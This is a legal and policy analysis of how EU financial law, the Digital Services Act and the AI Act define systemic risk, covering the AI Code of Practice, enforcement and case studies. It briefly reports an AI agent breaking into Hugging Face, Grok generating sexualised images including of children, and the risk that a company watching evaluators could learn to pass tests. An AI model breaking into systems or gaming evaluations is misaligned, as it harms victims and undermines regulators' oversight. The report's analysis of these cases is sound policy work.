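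| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

If the hospitals can restore their files from backups, the disruption may be reversible, and the company would have five days to send its first report. It must send further reports at least every four weeks and a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The attack probably also undermines the company's reasons for calling the risk acceptable. If so, it must reassess the model and update its Model Report.

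### Who sets the limits?

Each company sets its own limits. If a rival had set its tier 2 limit at 40 break-ins instead of 20, it could release a model with the same score without adding safeguards. The Code requires both companies to justify their limits but provides no common scale.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has the same weakness, since platforms rate their risks on scales of their own. The Code is stricter because a company must fix its tiers in advance, so it can't easily choose a scale that suits the result, and must not release a model whose risks fail its own test. But platforms must publish their assessments, while AI companies need only publish summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

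The Code also lets a company skip outside testing and the six-monthly updates for a model that is no riskier than a "safe reference model". Any model that was on the market before the Code was published can serve as the reference if the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This could weaken the Code, because a model that never went through its procedure can become the standard for later ones.

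### What experts recommended in 2024

Before the Code was finished, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They drew the measures from the literature and refined them with the help of a workshop in California. The experts rated how effectively each measure would reduce four risks named in the AI Act's recitals: disruption of critical sectors; harm to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and bias and discrimination.

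Eight measures stood out. For each, the percentages are the lowest and highest shares of experts, across the four risks, who agreed that it would be effective.

| Measure | Agreement | In the final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | Reports to authorities, but no duty to warn other companies |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | Required |
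| Independent audit of the model before release | 62–87% | Tests by outsiders, with exceptions |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% | An example of good practice |
| Outside assessment of the company's own testing | 63–83% | No separate duty |
| Risk committees, risk officers and similar structures | 59–79% | Clear responsibilities required, and a risk committee is one way to show them |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | 51–84% | An example of a safeguard |
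| Third-party limits that halt development or release | 51–78% | Companies set their own limits |

The overlap doesn't show that the survey influenced the Code, because Uuk and colleagues chose measures that experts had already recommended or that some companies already used. The survey also measured expert opinion rather than how well the measures worked. About 80% of the experts worked at universities or non-profit organisations and only 8% in industry. They rated each measure on the assumption that the law would require it and competent regulators would oversee it, so the figures are a best case.

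The drafters may have let companies set their own limits because nobody had agreed on what the limits should be. Feasibility does not explain the choice, since at least 91% of the experts thought each measure was technically feasible.

### The dispute over fundamental rights

The drafters changed the place of fundamental rights in the Code several times. The second draft separated the main systemic risks from "additional risks for consideration", which included risks to fundamental rights. The third draft, of March 2025, also moved discrimination to the optional list, according to Tech Policy Press, and kept only the four risks that are compulsory today on the main list.

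The third draft's stated reason was that other rules, including the rest of the AI Act, data protection law and the DSA, deal better with these risks. This argument has some merit, because whether a model discriminates often depends on what a customer builds with it, and a company that sells hiring software knows more about hiring than the model's developer does. The experts who led the drafting also wanted the Commission to declare that the duties cover only risks specific to the most advanced models, which would seem to exclude discrimination, since older models discriminate too.

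The digital rights group CDT disagreed, arguing in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that existing laws do not deal with the rights risks that come from the models themselves. For example, if a hiring tool inherits a bias from the model underneath, its seller can test the tool but usually can't retrain the model. Civil society groups also protested in an open letter, CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), that assessing the risk of child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images would become voluntary. Some of the Act's negotiators, including the MEP Brando Benifei, objected as well.

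As a compromise, the final Code leaves rights out of the four specified risks but requires every signatory to consider them under Measure 2.1. If a company finds that its model poses a systemic risk to privacy, for example, it has to write scenarios, test the model and decide whether the risk is acceptable, much as it would for a cyber risk. If tiers don't suit the risk, it may use other criteria.

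However, the company decides whether the risk is systemic. It can conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities because older models pose it too. The company must describe in the Model Report how it identified its risks, so the AI Office can challenge the conclusion, but people outside the company and the AI Office might never see the report. Whatever the company concludes, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights remains a reportable incident.

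Benifei told IAPP, an association for privacy experts, that the final text contained important provisions on rights and that providers had won important concessions. The human rights organisation WITNESS called the Code a significant step but criticised the closed-door talks with industry during drafting.

The argument that other laws would fill the gap has since weakened. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, which cover hiring software, to December 2027. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that when enforcement against model providers began in August, the Commission named threats to fundamental rights alongside the four specified risks. That statement doesn't change the Code, but a provider that dismisses risks to fundamental rights in a single sentence would be taking a risk.

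### Who signed, and what the Commission can do

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta signed nothing. Article 55 applies to non-signatories too. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects non-signatories to comply with the three chapters in another way. The voluntary Code may therefore become the standard for all providers in practice.

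The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, it can demand documents and information from a company, and may hold an informal dialogue with the company first. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model. It can also order a company to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

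*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the European Commission's detailed rules for evaluations. The Commission may demand access to a model's weights, its source code and anything else the company's own employees can reach. It can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, which is sensible because a company that watched the tests could learn how to pass them. Outside experts can run the evaluations, but the Commission must consider any contracts they had with AI companies in the previous year.

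In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the law. In ordinary cases, a company has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million, half the maximum under the DSA.

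The Commission also depends on tips. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules. In July 2025, the Code's lead drafters had asked for a whistleblower channel. The general complaints form for the public doesn't cover model providers' duties.

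### The first months of enforcement

In July 2026, an AI agent running on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident tested the systemic-risk category and involved both loss of control and cyber offence.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler dates them to 24 August and the legal news site Mondaq to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received them, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The later date probably comes from a post that weekend by Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, quoted in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

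According to Mondaq, there were two sets of questions. One, about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. Other reports also link the figure of 30 to the safety questions. Mätzler confirms only that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

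A request is a preliminary step and doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. But on 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for AI providers to get their advanced models under control, and mentioned recalls as a last resort (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

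It is doubtful that the AI Office has enough staff for this work. In July 2026 it had 145, including 38 in its safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, Soares reports. The Code's lead drafters had wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the EU had launched a team of 38 at the end of July. This may not mean that 38 new people have started work, because the existing safety team also has 38 people and the Commission has requested 38 extra posts for 2027.

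Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate its few staff on the small number of companies with the most capable models, and that its first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Help Net Security reports that Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year. An order to stop using a system until it complies could cost a company more than a fine.

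By early December 2026 the Commission appeared not to have fined any model provider under the AI Act or opened formal proceedings against one. Four months is too short to judge its enforcement, since its first fine for a breach of the DSA's risk duties came almost three years after those duties began to apply.

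## Do the three definitions catch the same harms?

The table compares the three meanings of systemic risk as the law stood in early December 2026.

| | Financial regulation | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has extra duties | Systemically important banks and other financial firms, and their critical technology suppliers | Very large platforms, including search engines | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models |
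| Threshold | For global banks, a score of 130 | 45 million average monthly users in the EU | High-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP, or a Commission decision |
| What the law protects | The financial system and, through it, the wider economy | Users and society, including rights, health, elections and public security | The Union market, health, safety, public security, rights and society |
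| How harm spreads | From firm to firm, or through a common exposure | Among a platform's users | From a model into the products built on it |
| Kind of harm | Economic | Mostly non-economic | Either, if it is specific to the best models' capabilities |
| Supervisor | The ESRB for the whole system, the ECB and national authorities for banks | The Commission | The Commission, through the AI Office |

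A harm can fall outside a law because it doesn't fit the definition, or because the law doesn't cover the company behind it. If a chatbot with 30 million EU users gives out false polling dates, for example, the harm is on the DSA's list, but the company has no duty to assess that harm because the chatbot has too few users.

### Many banks rely on one AI model

Suppose ten banks use AI to trade the same bond, and each sale lowers the price by 1% while each purchase raises it by 1%. If the banks use ten different models, bad news might lead five to sell, four to buy and one to wait, and the price falls by about 1%. If all ten use the same model, they all sell and the price falls by about 10%. The model may treat that fall as more bad news and sell again.

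Anat Keller, Clara Martins Pereira and Martinho Lucas Pires examine this kind of herding in a chapter of *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (Sousa Antunes, Freitas and colleagues, 2024). They point out that financial firms mostly buy AI from a handful of technology companies, so a cyberattack on one supplier could stop many firms' systems at once. Even when the systems work, models trained on similar data may make similar predictions. Before the 2007–2009 crisis, international capital rules similarly relied heavily on credit rating agencies whose models misjudged the risks. AI models also learn from past events, and most models used in finance had never faced a crisis when the chapter was written in early 2023. Retraining them is expensive, so banks may put it off.

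The financial definition covers both a failure of the shared model and herding. Article 2(c) of the ESRB Regulation requires "a risk of disruption in the financial system" with serious consequences for the economy and the internal market, whatever the cause. Rules that would reduce the risk are harder to find. The score for global banks has no indicator for shared software. DORA lets the financial authorities oversee a critical AI supplier, but its main purpose is to keep services running, and banks that share a model can trade alike even when it runs perfectly. Keller and colleagues suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on algorithmic trading, which require stress tests and circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast.

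In 2020, the ESRB warned that someone could manipulate algorithms to send false signals to trading units and trigger a systemic crisis. In 2023, the EU's securities regulator acknowledged that AI in algorithmic trading could pose systemic risks.

The DSA doesn't apply to this case. Banks are not platforms, and none of the four categories in Article 34(1) concerns financial stability.

Keller and her co-authors criticised the proposed AI Act for regulating only one financial use of AI, credit scoring, and for basing its "high risk" test on how many individuals a system could harm. That test misses losses that spread from one institution to the next. Lawmakers have since added the systemic-risk category, which closes only part of the gap. A market crash clearly has "a significant impact on the Union market", and a shared model can pass its faults to every bank that uses it. But the risk must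 also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the best models, and banks can herd just as easily by following a mediocre model. A model built only for trading isn't a general-purpose model, so its developer has no systemic-risk duties.

Article 74 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has financial supervisors check the high-risk AI systems that banks use to provide financial services. National banking supervisors should also tell the ECB about anything that could matter for its own supervision. But the high-risk list includes credit scoring and not bond trading, so the ECB is more likely to hear about an unfair loan decision than about ten banks using the same trading model.

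### A frontier model helps someone make a biological weapon

The AI Act's definition fits this case best. It covers "reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security", so it applies before anyone has made a weapon.

Hacker and colleagues accept a reading of "specific" that also requires the best models to give attackers significantly more help than older ones. Suppose a company gives 120 volunteers a harmless laboratory task that resembles one step in making a pathogen. Of the 40 who use only a search engine, 10 succeed, compared with 12 of the 40 who use an older model and 24 of the 40 who use the new one. The new model clearly gives help that the older one doesn't. Companies that sign the Code of Practice must assess the risk of biological weapons whatever the result.

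The DSA also lists public health and public security, but it covers this danger only if a very large platform or search engine offers the model. A developer that sells access directly to laboratories has no duties under the DSA. A pandemic could disrupt the financial system and so meet the definition in Article 2(c) of financial law, but the ESRB can't order an AI developer to change its model.

### Hiring tools built on one model discriminate

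Suppose screening software wrongly rejects 30% of the qualified applicants from a minority group, and a qualified woman from that group applies for ten jobs. If the employers use ten tools whose mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about six in a million. If all ten tools run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the chance is 30%. Each tool has the same error rate in both situations, so an inspector who tested them one at a time would not see the difference.

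Hacker and colleagues conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk in the AI Act's sense because it violates fundamental rights and affects the market, since employers miss good candidates. They find mixed evidence on whether the risk is specific to the most advanced models. Some training methods reduce open bias in larger models, but one study found that implicit bias grew with size in the Llama and GPT families. They therefore add that people use advanced models more widely and trust them more, so the same bias does more harm.

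The argument from wide use is the weakest part of Hacker and colleagues' case. Article 3(65) ties the risk to "high-impact capabilities", and having many customers is not a capability. A company that sells hiring software may also choose a cheaper, older model to sort CVs, and that model's bias could affect more applicants than a frontier model's. Recital 110 supports their argument by linking systemic risk to reach as well as capabilities, but a recital can't override the article. The Code, which they also cite, requires providers to consider discrimination but lets them decide that it isn't systemic.

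Under the DSA, coverage depends on who offers the tool. Article 34(1)(b) lists non-discrimination, so LinkedIn, a very large platform, would have to assess a biased tool on its own site. If an independent company sold the same tool to employers, the DSA would not apply. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will apply to that company only from December 2027. Until then, applicants have to rely mainly on equality and data protection law. The financial definition doesn't cover hiring discrimination, because even widespread discrimination need not disrupt the financial system.

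### Chatbots spread false statements

Hacker and colleagues think the AI Act's definition of systemic risk doesn't easily cover false statements, often called hallucinations. They cite a test in which GPT-3.5 had a hallucination rate of 40% and GPT-4 had a rate of 29%, and another in which two legal research tools had rates of 17% and 33%. Those models are several generations old, so the figures don't describe today's chatbots, but they illustrate the problem with the definition. Larger and newer models have tended to make fewer false statements, so the risk seems to be lower in the most advanced models rather than specific to them. The paper leaves only a "narrow road" to including it. The most advanced models may present falsehoods more convincingly, with references that look right, and people may be more likely to act on them.

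That downward trend is not guaranteed. Suppose an older model answers 50 out of 100 questions correctly, responds "I don't know" to 40 and gets 10 wrong. A newer model answers 80 correctly and guesses wrong on the other 20. It gives more correct answers but also twice as many false ones. Whether the best models are worse therefore depends partly on how their developers train them to handle questions they can't answer.

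Hacker and colleagues argue that wide use makes bias a risk specific to the best models, but they don't extend the argument to falsehoods. If it holds for bias, it should hold for falsehoods too. A chatbot that gives a billion answers a day and gets 2% wrong makes 20 million false statements, while one that gives 50 million answers and gets 10% wrong makes 5 million.

Whether the DSA covers a false statement depends on its subject. A false claim about a candidate falls under Article 34(1)(c), a false accusation against a private person under (b), and dangerous medical advice under (d). The wrong date for a medieval battle falls under none of them. A single error, such as ChatGPT wrongly linking a Norwegian man to child murder, would not normally be systemic, though the general risk of such errors could be.

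When Hacker and colleagues wrote, the DSA's risk duties covered chatbots only inside a designated platform or search engine. That changed on 31 August 2026, when the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. It also designated Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms that day, bringing the total to 28 services, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). The decision covers ChatGPT itself, not only its search function, as Search Engine Journal reports. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU and has until the end of December to comply, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

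Lawyers had disagreed about whether a chatbot can be a search engine. Calvet-Bademunt and Barata (2024) argued in *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act* that a stand-alone service that creates new content doesn't fit the DSA's categories of companies that carry or store other people's information, though they noted that chatbots and search engines were becoming harder to tell apart. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that a service that writes an answer instead of listing links can still be a search engine, because its function is what matters. The DSA's definition of a search engine supports this view, because it covers results "in any format". But ChatGPT can also answer without searching the web, and OpenAI could argue that the definition doesn't cover those answers. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026)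 expect that supervision over the coming months will have to settle many such questions.

False statements could also create a financial risk. If a popular chatbot told thousands of depositors that their bank was about to fail, they might withdraw enough money to cause the failure. Article 2(c) would cover the resulting disruption if it was serious enough, but banking supervisors could help only the bank and could not correct the chatbot.

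### The energy use of AI

Hacker and colleagues argue that AI's environmental damage is a systemic risk under both the AI Act and the DSA. Larger models generally need more computing power, electricity and cooling water, and reasoning models use more energy per answer. They count the economic damage from climate change, which the European Environment Agency and the ECB have studied, as an impact on the Union market. The Code also lists risks to the environment among those that providers should consider.

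This is the most doubtful of their conclusions about the AI Act. Energy use depends on how much computing a model needs, not directly on what it can do. If engineers halve a model's electricity use without changing its answers, its environmental harm falls while its capabilities stay the same, so the harm is hardly "specific to" those capabilities. Emissions from different data centres also add up rather than spreading "across the value chain", as a security flaw does when companies build products on a faulty model. Elsewhere in the paper, Hacker and colleagues themselves say that environmental damage "fits only awkwardly" into a definition based on the market.

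Their argument that the best models do disproportionate damage is also incomplete, because total energy use depends partly on how often people use a model. Suppose a frontier model uses ten units of electricity per answer and gives 100 million answers a day, while an older one uses one unit and gives five billion. The older model uses five times as much electricity in total, but only the frontier model's electricity use could be a systemic risk under the Act.

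To bring climate harm under the DSA, Hacker and colleagues rely on public health and fundamental rights, since climate change threatens both and courts increasingly treat environmental damage as a rights issue. But the DSA's list of systemic risks does not include the environment itself, and it would be hard to show how much one platform's electricity use harms anyone's health. Climate damage can also threaten banks and insurers, but financial supervisors would examine those firms' losses, not AI's electricity use.

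### Grok's sexualised images on X

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that this produced at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. Hacker and colleagues call the case a nearly perfect example of a risk that arises when a company builds a model into a platform, because Grok made the images and X spread them.

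The DSA clearly covers this harm, both as illegal content under Article 34(1)(a) and as gender-based violence and harm to minors under point (d). Yet none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One of them described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread as a "low risk item".

Article 34(1) covers risks from a service "and its related systems", which weakens any argument by X that Grok is a separate service. Vergnolle examined the corporate and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that X should have assessed Grok, either as part of its service or as a related system. Calvet-Bademunt and Barata had suggested in 2024 that private conversations with a chatbot on a platform would in principle fall outside the DSA's rules for that platform. That objection is weaker here because the images circulated on X itself.

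The Commission opened its investigation in January 2026, and it was still open on 3 December. Vergnolle thinks the outcome will show whether the risk duties work at all, since no one disputes that such images are illegal. Ofcom, the British regulator, also opened an investigation in January. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* reported findings that Grok was still producing sexualised images even when users said the people shown had not consented. Ofcom also announced new restrictions on Grok and began deciding whether X had broken British law.

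The AI Act's definition of systemic risk probably doesn't cover the images, because much simpler image models can also undress people in photographs, so the risk is not specific to the best ones. The financial definition doesn't cover them either. The EU banned such tools, whatever their size, from 2 December 2026. Under Article 5, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, a company may not supply an AI system meant to make sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a general image tool if such results are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the tool lacks adequate safeguards.

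Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced the DSA. She has a strong point about X, because the DSA already required it to look for this danger. But the ban also covers the maker of a small "nudify" app with 50,000 users, who has no risk-assessment duties under the DSA. The ban doesn't cover people who misuse such tools for purely personal purposes, because the AI Act exempts them, though they may still break national criminal law.

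### When a model runs inside a platform

A model built into a very large platform can come under both the DSA and the AI Act. Recital 118 of the AI Act, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 118*, subjects such models to the DSA's risk-management rules. The AI Act's corresponding duties "should be presumed to be fulfilled", as Hacker and colleagues quote the recital, unless significant systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover "emerge and are identified".

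Grok shows why this presumption is risky. X left Grok out of its DSA assessments, so none of them could replace the assessment under the AI Act. Calvet-Bademunt and Barata read the presumption as applying only to models that comply with the DSA, so X would not benefit from it. But even a company that complies may miss the risks that would end the presumption, because it might skip the tests that could reveal them.

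OpenAI would have a weak argument for using its DSA assessment of ChatGPT to skip the stricter tests in the Code of Practice. The DSA's list includes public security, so OpenAI could argue that the assessment covers the risk of biological weapons. But a recital can't cancel the duties in Article 55, and the assessment would not cover the models OpenAI sells to companies that build their own products.

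The July 2026 amendment clarified who supervises what. The Commission already supervised general-purpose models, and Article 75 now gives the AI Office exclusive responsibility for many of the AI systems built on them.

| What needs supervision | Supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A chatbot from the model's developer or another company in its group | AI Office, with some exceptions |
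| An AI system built into a very large platform or search engine | AI Office |
| A hiring tool that an independent company builds on someone else's model | National authority |
| A bank's credit-scoring system | Usually the national financial supervisor |

If a national authority suspects that a chatbot inside a very large platform breaks the AI Act, it can ask the AI Office to investigate. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will.

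The AI Office and the team that enforces the DSA both belong to the Commission, but they have to coordinate. According to recital 32 of the amendment on EUR-Lex, the "first point of entry" for examining AI built into a platform is the platform's DSA risk assessment, safeguards and audit. The DSA team may ask the AI Office for its opinion, and the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. Information from one investigation can support the other only if the company agrees. If X gave the DSA team its internal tests of Grok but did not agree to share them, the AI Office might have to demand the same documents itself.

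The recital also requires the authorities to respect the principle that nobody should be punished twice for the same offence, and to take earlier fines into account. A fine for failing to assess Grok would not necessarily rule out another for supplying a banned tool, because these are different breaches. But the ban only began to apply in December 2026, so the AI Office can't use it to punish X or Grok's developer for the images Grok produced the previous winter. The office could act if Grok still produces such images.

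### Harms covered twice and harms covered by none

The AI Act and the DSA can apply to the same harm but cover different companies. With nudify tools, the AI Act covers the company that makes the app, and the DSA covers the store or search engine that helps people find it. When the ban on these tools took effect, the Commission also sent questions under the DSA to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*.

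The overlap is more of a burden when one company must assess the same danger under both laws, as OpenAI may have to for manipulation or dangerous medical advice. Two assessments can still miss a risk that comes from combining a model with a platform. Suppose a developer finds that its image model produces one harmful picture per 10,000 requests and considers that acceptable. A platform that has assessed only the pictures its users upload then adds the model, and its ranking system shows each harmful picture to a million people. Hacker and colleagues therefore want companies to assess the model and the platform together.

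The clearest gap is harm from ordinary models in ordinary products. Suppose 20 million pupils in the EU use a homework app built on a two-year-old model, and the app gives them false information about vaccines. The model is too weak for the AI Act's systemic-risk category, and the app has too few users for the DSA's. If the app only explains homework and doesn't grade pupils or decide on their admission, it is probably not a high-risk AI system either. Consumer law may help after someone has been misled, but nobody has to look for the problem in advance.

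Another gap arises when no single company causes the harm. Hacker and colleagues describe how several models can fail together, for instance because their developers used similar training data. If ten developers' models all recommend the same insecure code, an attacker could break into products built on any of them, yet each developer has to assess only its own model. The scientific panel's alerts to the AI Office under Article 90 also concern individual models. In finance, the ESRB monitors the system as a whole, so it could at least issue a warning if many banks made the same mistake.

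## Who decides what counts as a systemic risk?

Somebody has to interpret phrases such as "serious negative consequences" in the ESRB Regulation, "civic discourse" in the Digital Services Act (DSA) and "society as a whole" in the AI Act before they can affect a company. Whoever interprets them decides in practice which harms companies must look for.

| | What legislators fixed | Who interprets the rest |
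|---|---|---|
| Financial regulation | The definition of systemic risk and the capital rules for banks | The Basel Committee, the ESRB and bank supervisors |
| DSA | Four categories of risk and the 45 million threshold | Platforms, then their auditors and the Commission |
| AI Act | The definition and the presumption based on training compute | Model providers, the experts who drafted the Code of Practice, and the AI Office |

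In finance, public officials make most of the decisions about what counts as a systemic risk. The Basel Committee chose the indicators, weights and threshold for global banks, and the banks report the figures.

Under the DSA, the platform first decides what counts as a systemic risk, as a Verfassungsblog post (2025) points out. Its auditor then has to judge the result without a common standard. *Click, Branch, Audit* notes that the Act leaves open which rights to put first and which indicators could credibly show that a platform has infringed them. The Commission has issued guidelines on elections (2024) and on minors (2025). But Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, finds that the existing guidance offers no theory of what makes a risk systemic and is written as if everyone already shared one.

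Researchers also help define systemic risk under the DSA. According to ISD's *Bridging Policy and Research under the DSA* (2026), lawmakers deliberately left the category for interested groups to define over time, and the law recognises researchers as one of those groups. Researchers who want a platform's unpublished data must show that their project helps to detect or understand systemic risks, so each successful request slightly extends what the term means in practice.

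Under the AI Act, the independent experts who drafted the Code gave the term much of its practical meaning by making four risks compulsory. Parliament doesn't vote on the Code, so some of the Act's negotiators had to object by letter to how it treats fundamental rights. Providers decide which other risks are systemic, and the AI Office can challenge their decisions. Carey argues that the Act makes uncertainty about systemic risk a permanent part of the law instead of resolving it.

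### Palumbo's constitutional argument

The EU treaties reserve some decisions to the legislature, which consists of Parliament and the Council. Palumbo (2025), in *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion*, argues that the DSA and the AI Act pass such decisions to companies and the Commission. The argument has five steps:

1. Only the legislature may make political choices. The Court of Justice set limits on delegating them in its 1958 Meroni ruling, about private bodies that ran a scrap-metal scheme for the steel industry, and restated the limits for EU agencies in its 2014 Short Selling ruling.
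2. A choice is political if it involves weighing conflicting interests with wide discretion, and if judges have no objective criteria for reviewing it.
3. Deciding what damages civic discourse, and how much damage is too much, is a choice of this kind.
4. Reducing such a risk can restrict other people's rights, for example when a platform shows a lawful post to fewer people. The legislature itself must provide the basis for serious restrictions of rights.
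5. Under the DSA and the AI Act, companies and the Commission make these choices, and neither is the legislature. The two regimes may therefore breach the treaties.

Suppose a week before an election, four million people see a video with the lawful but misleading claim that a candidate plans to halve pensions. The platform could leave it alone, label it or recommend it less. Palumbo thinks risk managers could present any of these as the appropriate response to disinformation. The choice depends on how they weigh free speech against a fair election, and parliaments are meant to settle that sort of question.

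### Do the old rulings apply?

The Short Selling ruling supports Palumbo's test but had a different outcome. The United Kingdom had challenged the EU securities regulator's emergency power to restrict short selling, which is betting that prices will fall. The Court let the regulator keep the power because the law defined it closely enough for judges to review its use. Delegating a power over a sensitive matter is therefore lawful if its limits are clear.

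Meroni seems closer because it involved private bodies, but those bodies helped run a compulsory scheme of charges on other companies, which a private business could not impose by itself. A platform can already recommend a video less under its own terms of use, so arguably the DSA delegates nothing to it. The best counterargument is that the DSA turns this freedom into a duty, which the Commission enforces with fines.

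The argument is stronger against the Commission. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the legislature delegate only the non-essential parts of a law to the Commission. If the Commission decides through enforcement what "civic discourse" means, it may be settling an essential part. But Article 290 concerns delegated acts, and the Commission applies Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA mainly through guidelines, talks and decisions on individual companies. Palumbo applies the underlying principle by analogy and acknowledges that the Court has never ruled on political discretion in risk-based regulation.

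### Can judges review a decision about civic discourse?

Palumbo distinguishes between the interests that the two laws protect. Fundamental rights are well-defined legal concepts with a large body of case law, but EU law does not define civic discourse. Palumbo suggests using the treaties, which mention democracy and public health, to interpret the listed interests. This gives some help, but a judge couldn't decide whether the pensions video needed a label just from knowing that the EU values democracy.

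One reply is that the Court accepts open wording. In a 2022 case, Poland challenged a rule that makes platforms responsible for keeping unauthorised copyright material off their sites. The Court upheld the rule, finding that lawmakers may need open terms to keep pace with change and may let companies choose the measures that work best. This reply is persuasive for dangerous chargers and other illegal products, where the law sets the goal and the platform chooses the means. It is less persuasive for civic discourse, where the platform also has to work out the goal.

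Another reply is that platforms can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. Judges can review the quality of evidence and reasoning for any risk on the list, and they don't need a theory of civic discourse to do so. For example, they can check whether an assessment relied on general information instead of evidence about the company's own site, which was the Commission's complaint against Temu. They would have much more trouble reviewing a Commission decision that a platform had gathered good evidence about the pensions video but should have acted on it differently.

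Judicial review also protects platforms better than their users. If the Commission persuades a platform in a meeting to recommend certain videos less, there may be no decision for anyone to challenge. A person who posted one of those videos sees only that the company acted. Palumbo (2025) makes a similar point about accountability in *Delegated Powers, Political Choices*, noting that private companies act, but do so because of legal duties and regulators' expectations.

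### Must platforms limit lawful speech?

Palumbo's claim about rights rests mainly on a 2012 ruling about surveillance of the EU's sea borders. The Council had adopted rules that let border guards stop ships, arrest people and take them elsewhere. The Court held that the legislature had to be involved in granting powers to interfere so seriously with people's rights, whether or not anyone used those powers.

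Recommending a video less is far milder than arresting someone at sea, and the Court has not settled how serious a restriction must be. Palumbo replies that small restrictions on lawful posts add up. If thousands of users see that videos about pensions lose their audience, some will stop making them, and public debate will suffer.

It is also unclear whether the DSA requires any such restriction. The legal scholar Martin Husovec, whom Palumbo cites, argues that Articles 34 and 35 provide for "limited risk management" and cannot oblige platforms to impose new restrictions on particular kinds of lawful content. On this reading, the Commission could ask a platform to switch off autoplay for everyone, but not to hide misleading videos about pensions. European courts have not yet decided the question.

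Most of the Commission's cases so far fit Husovec's reading fairly well because they concern illegal products, scam advertisements and addictive design. The case about TikTok's "rabbit holes" fits less clearly because it depends on some lawful videos being potentially harmful. However, the remedy the Commission wants, less reliance on watch time, would apply to videos on every subject.

Even so, a platform may restrict lawful posts without an order. Palumbo finds that major platforms already report such restrictions as ways of reducing systemic risk. A defender of the DSA can answer that the legislature authorised these measures and required them to be reasonable, proportionate and respectful of rights. Palumbo thinks these terms are too flexible to help, because the more serious a platform believes a risk to be, the more proportionate its measure seems.

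The argument about rights is weaker for the AI Act, since a model is not a forum where people publish. But people increasingly get information from chatbots, as they do from search engines. A developer that makes its model refuse detailed questions about viruses, to reduce the risk of biological weapons, also withholds answers from students and journalists. This restriction seems easier to justify than the one on the pensions video, because almost everyone agrees that a pandemic is bad.

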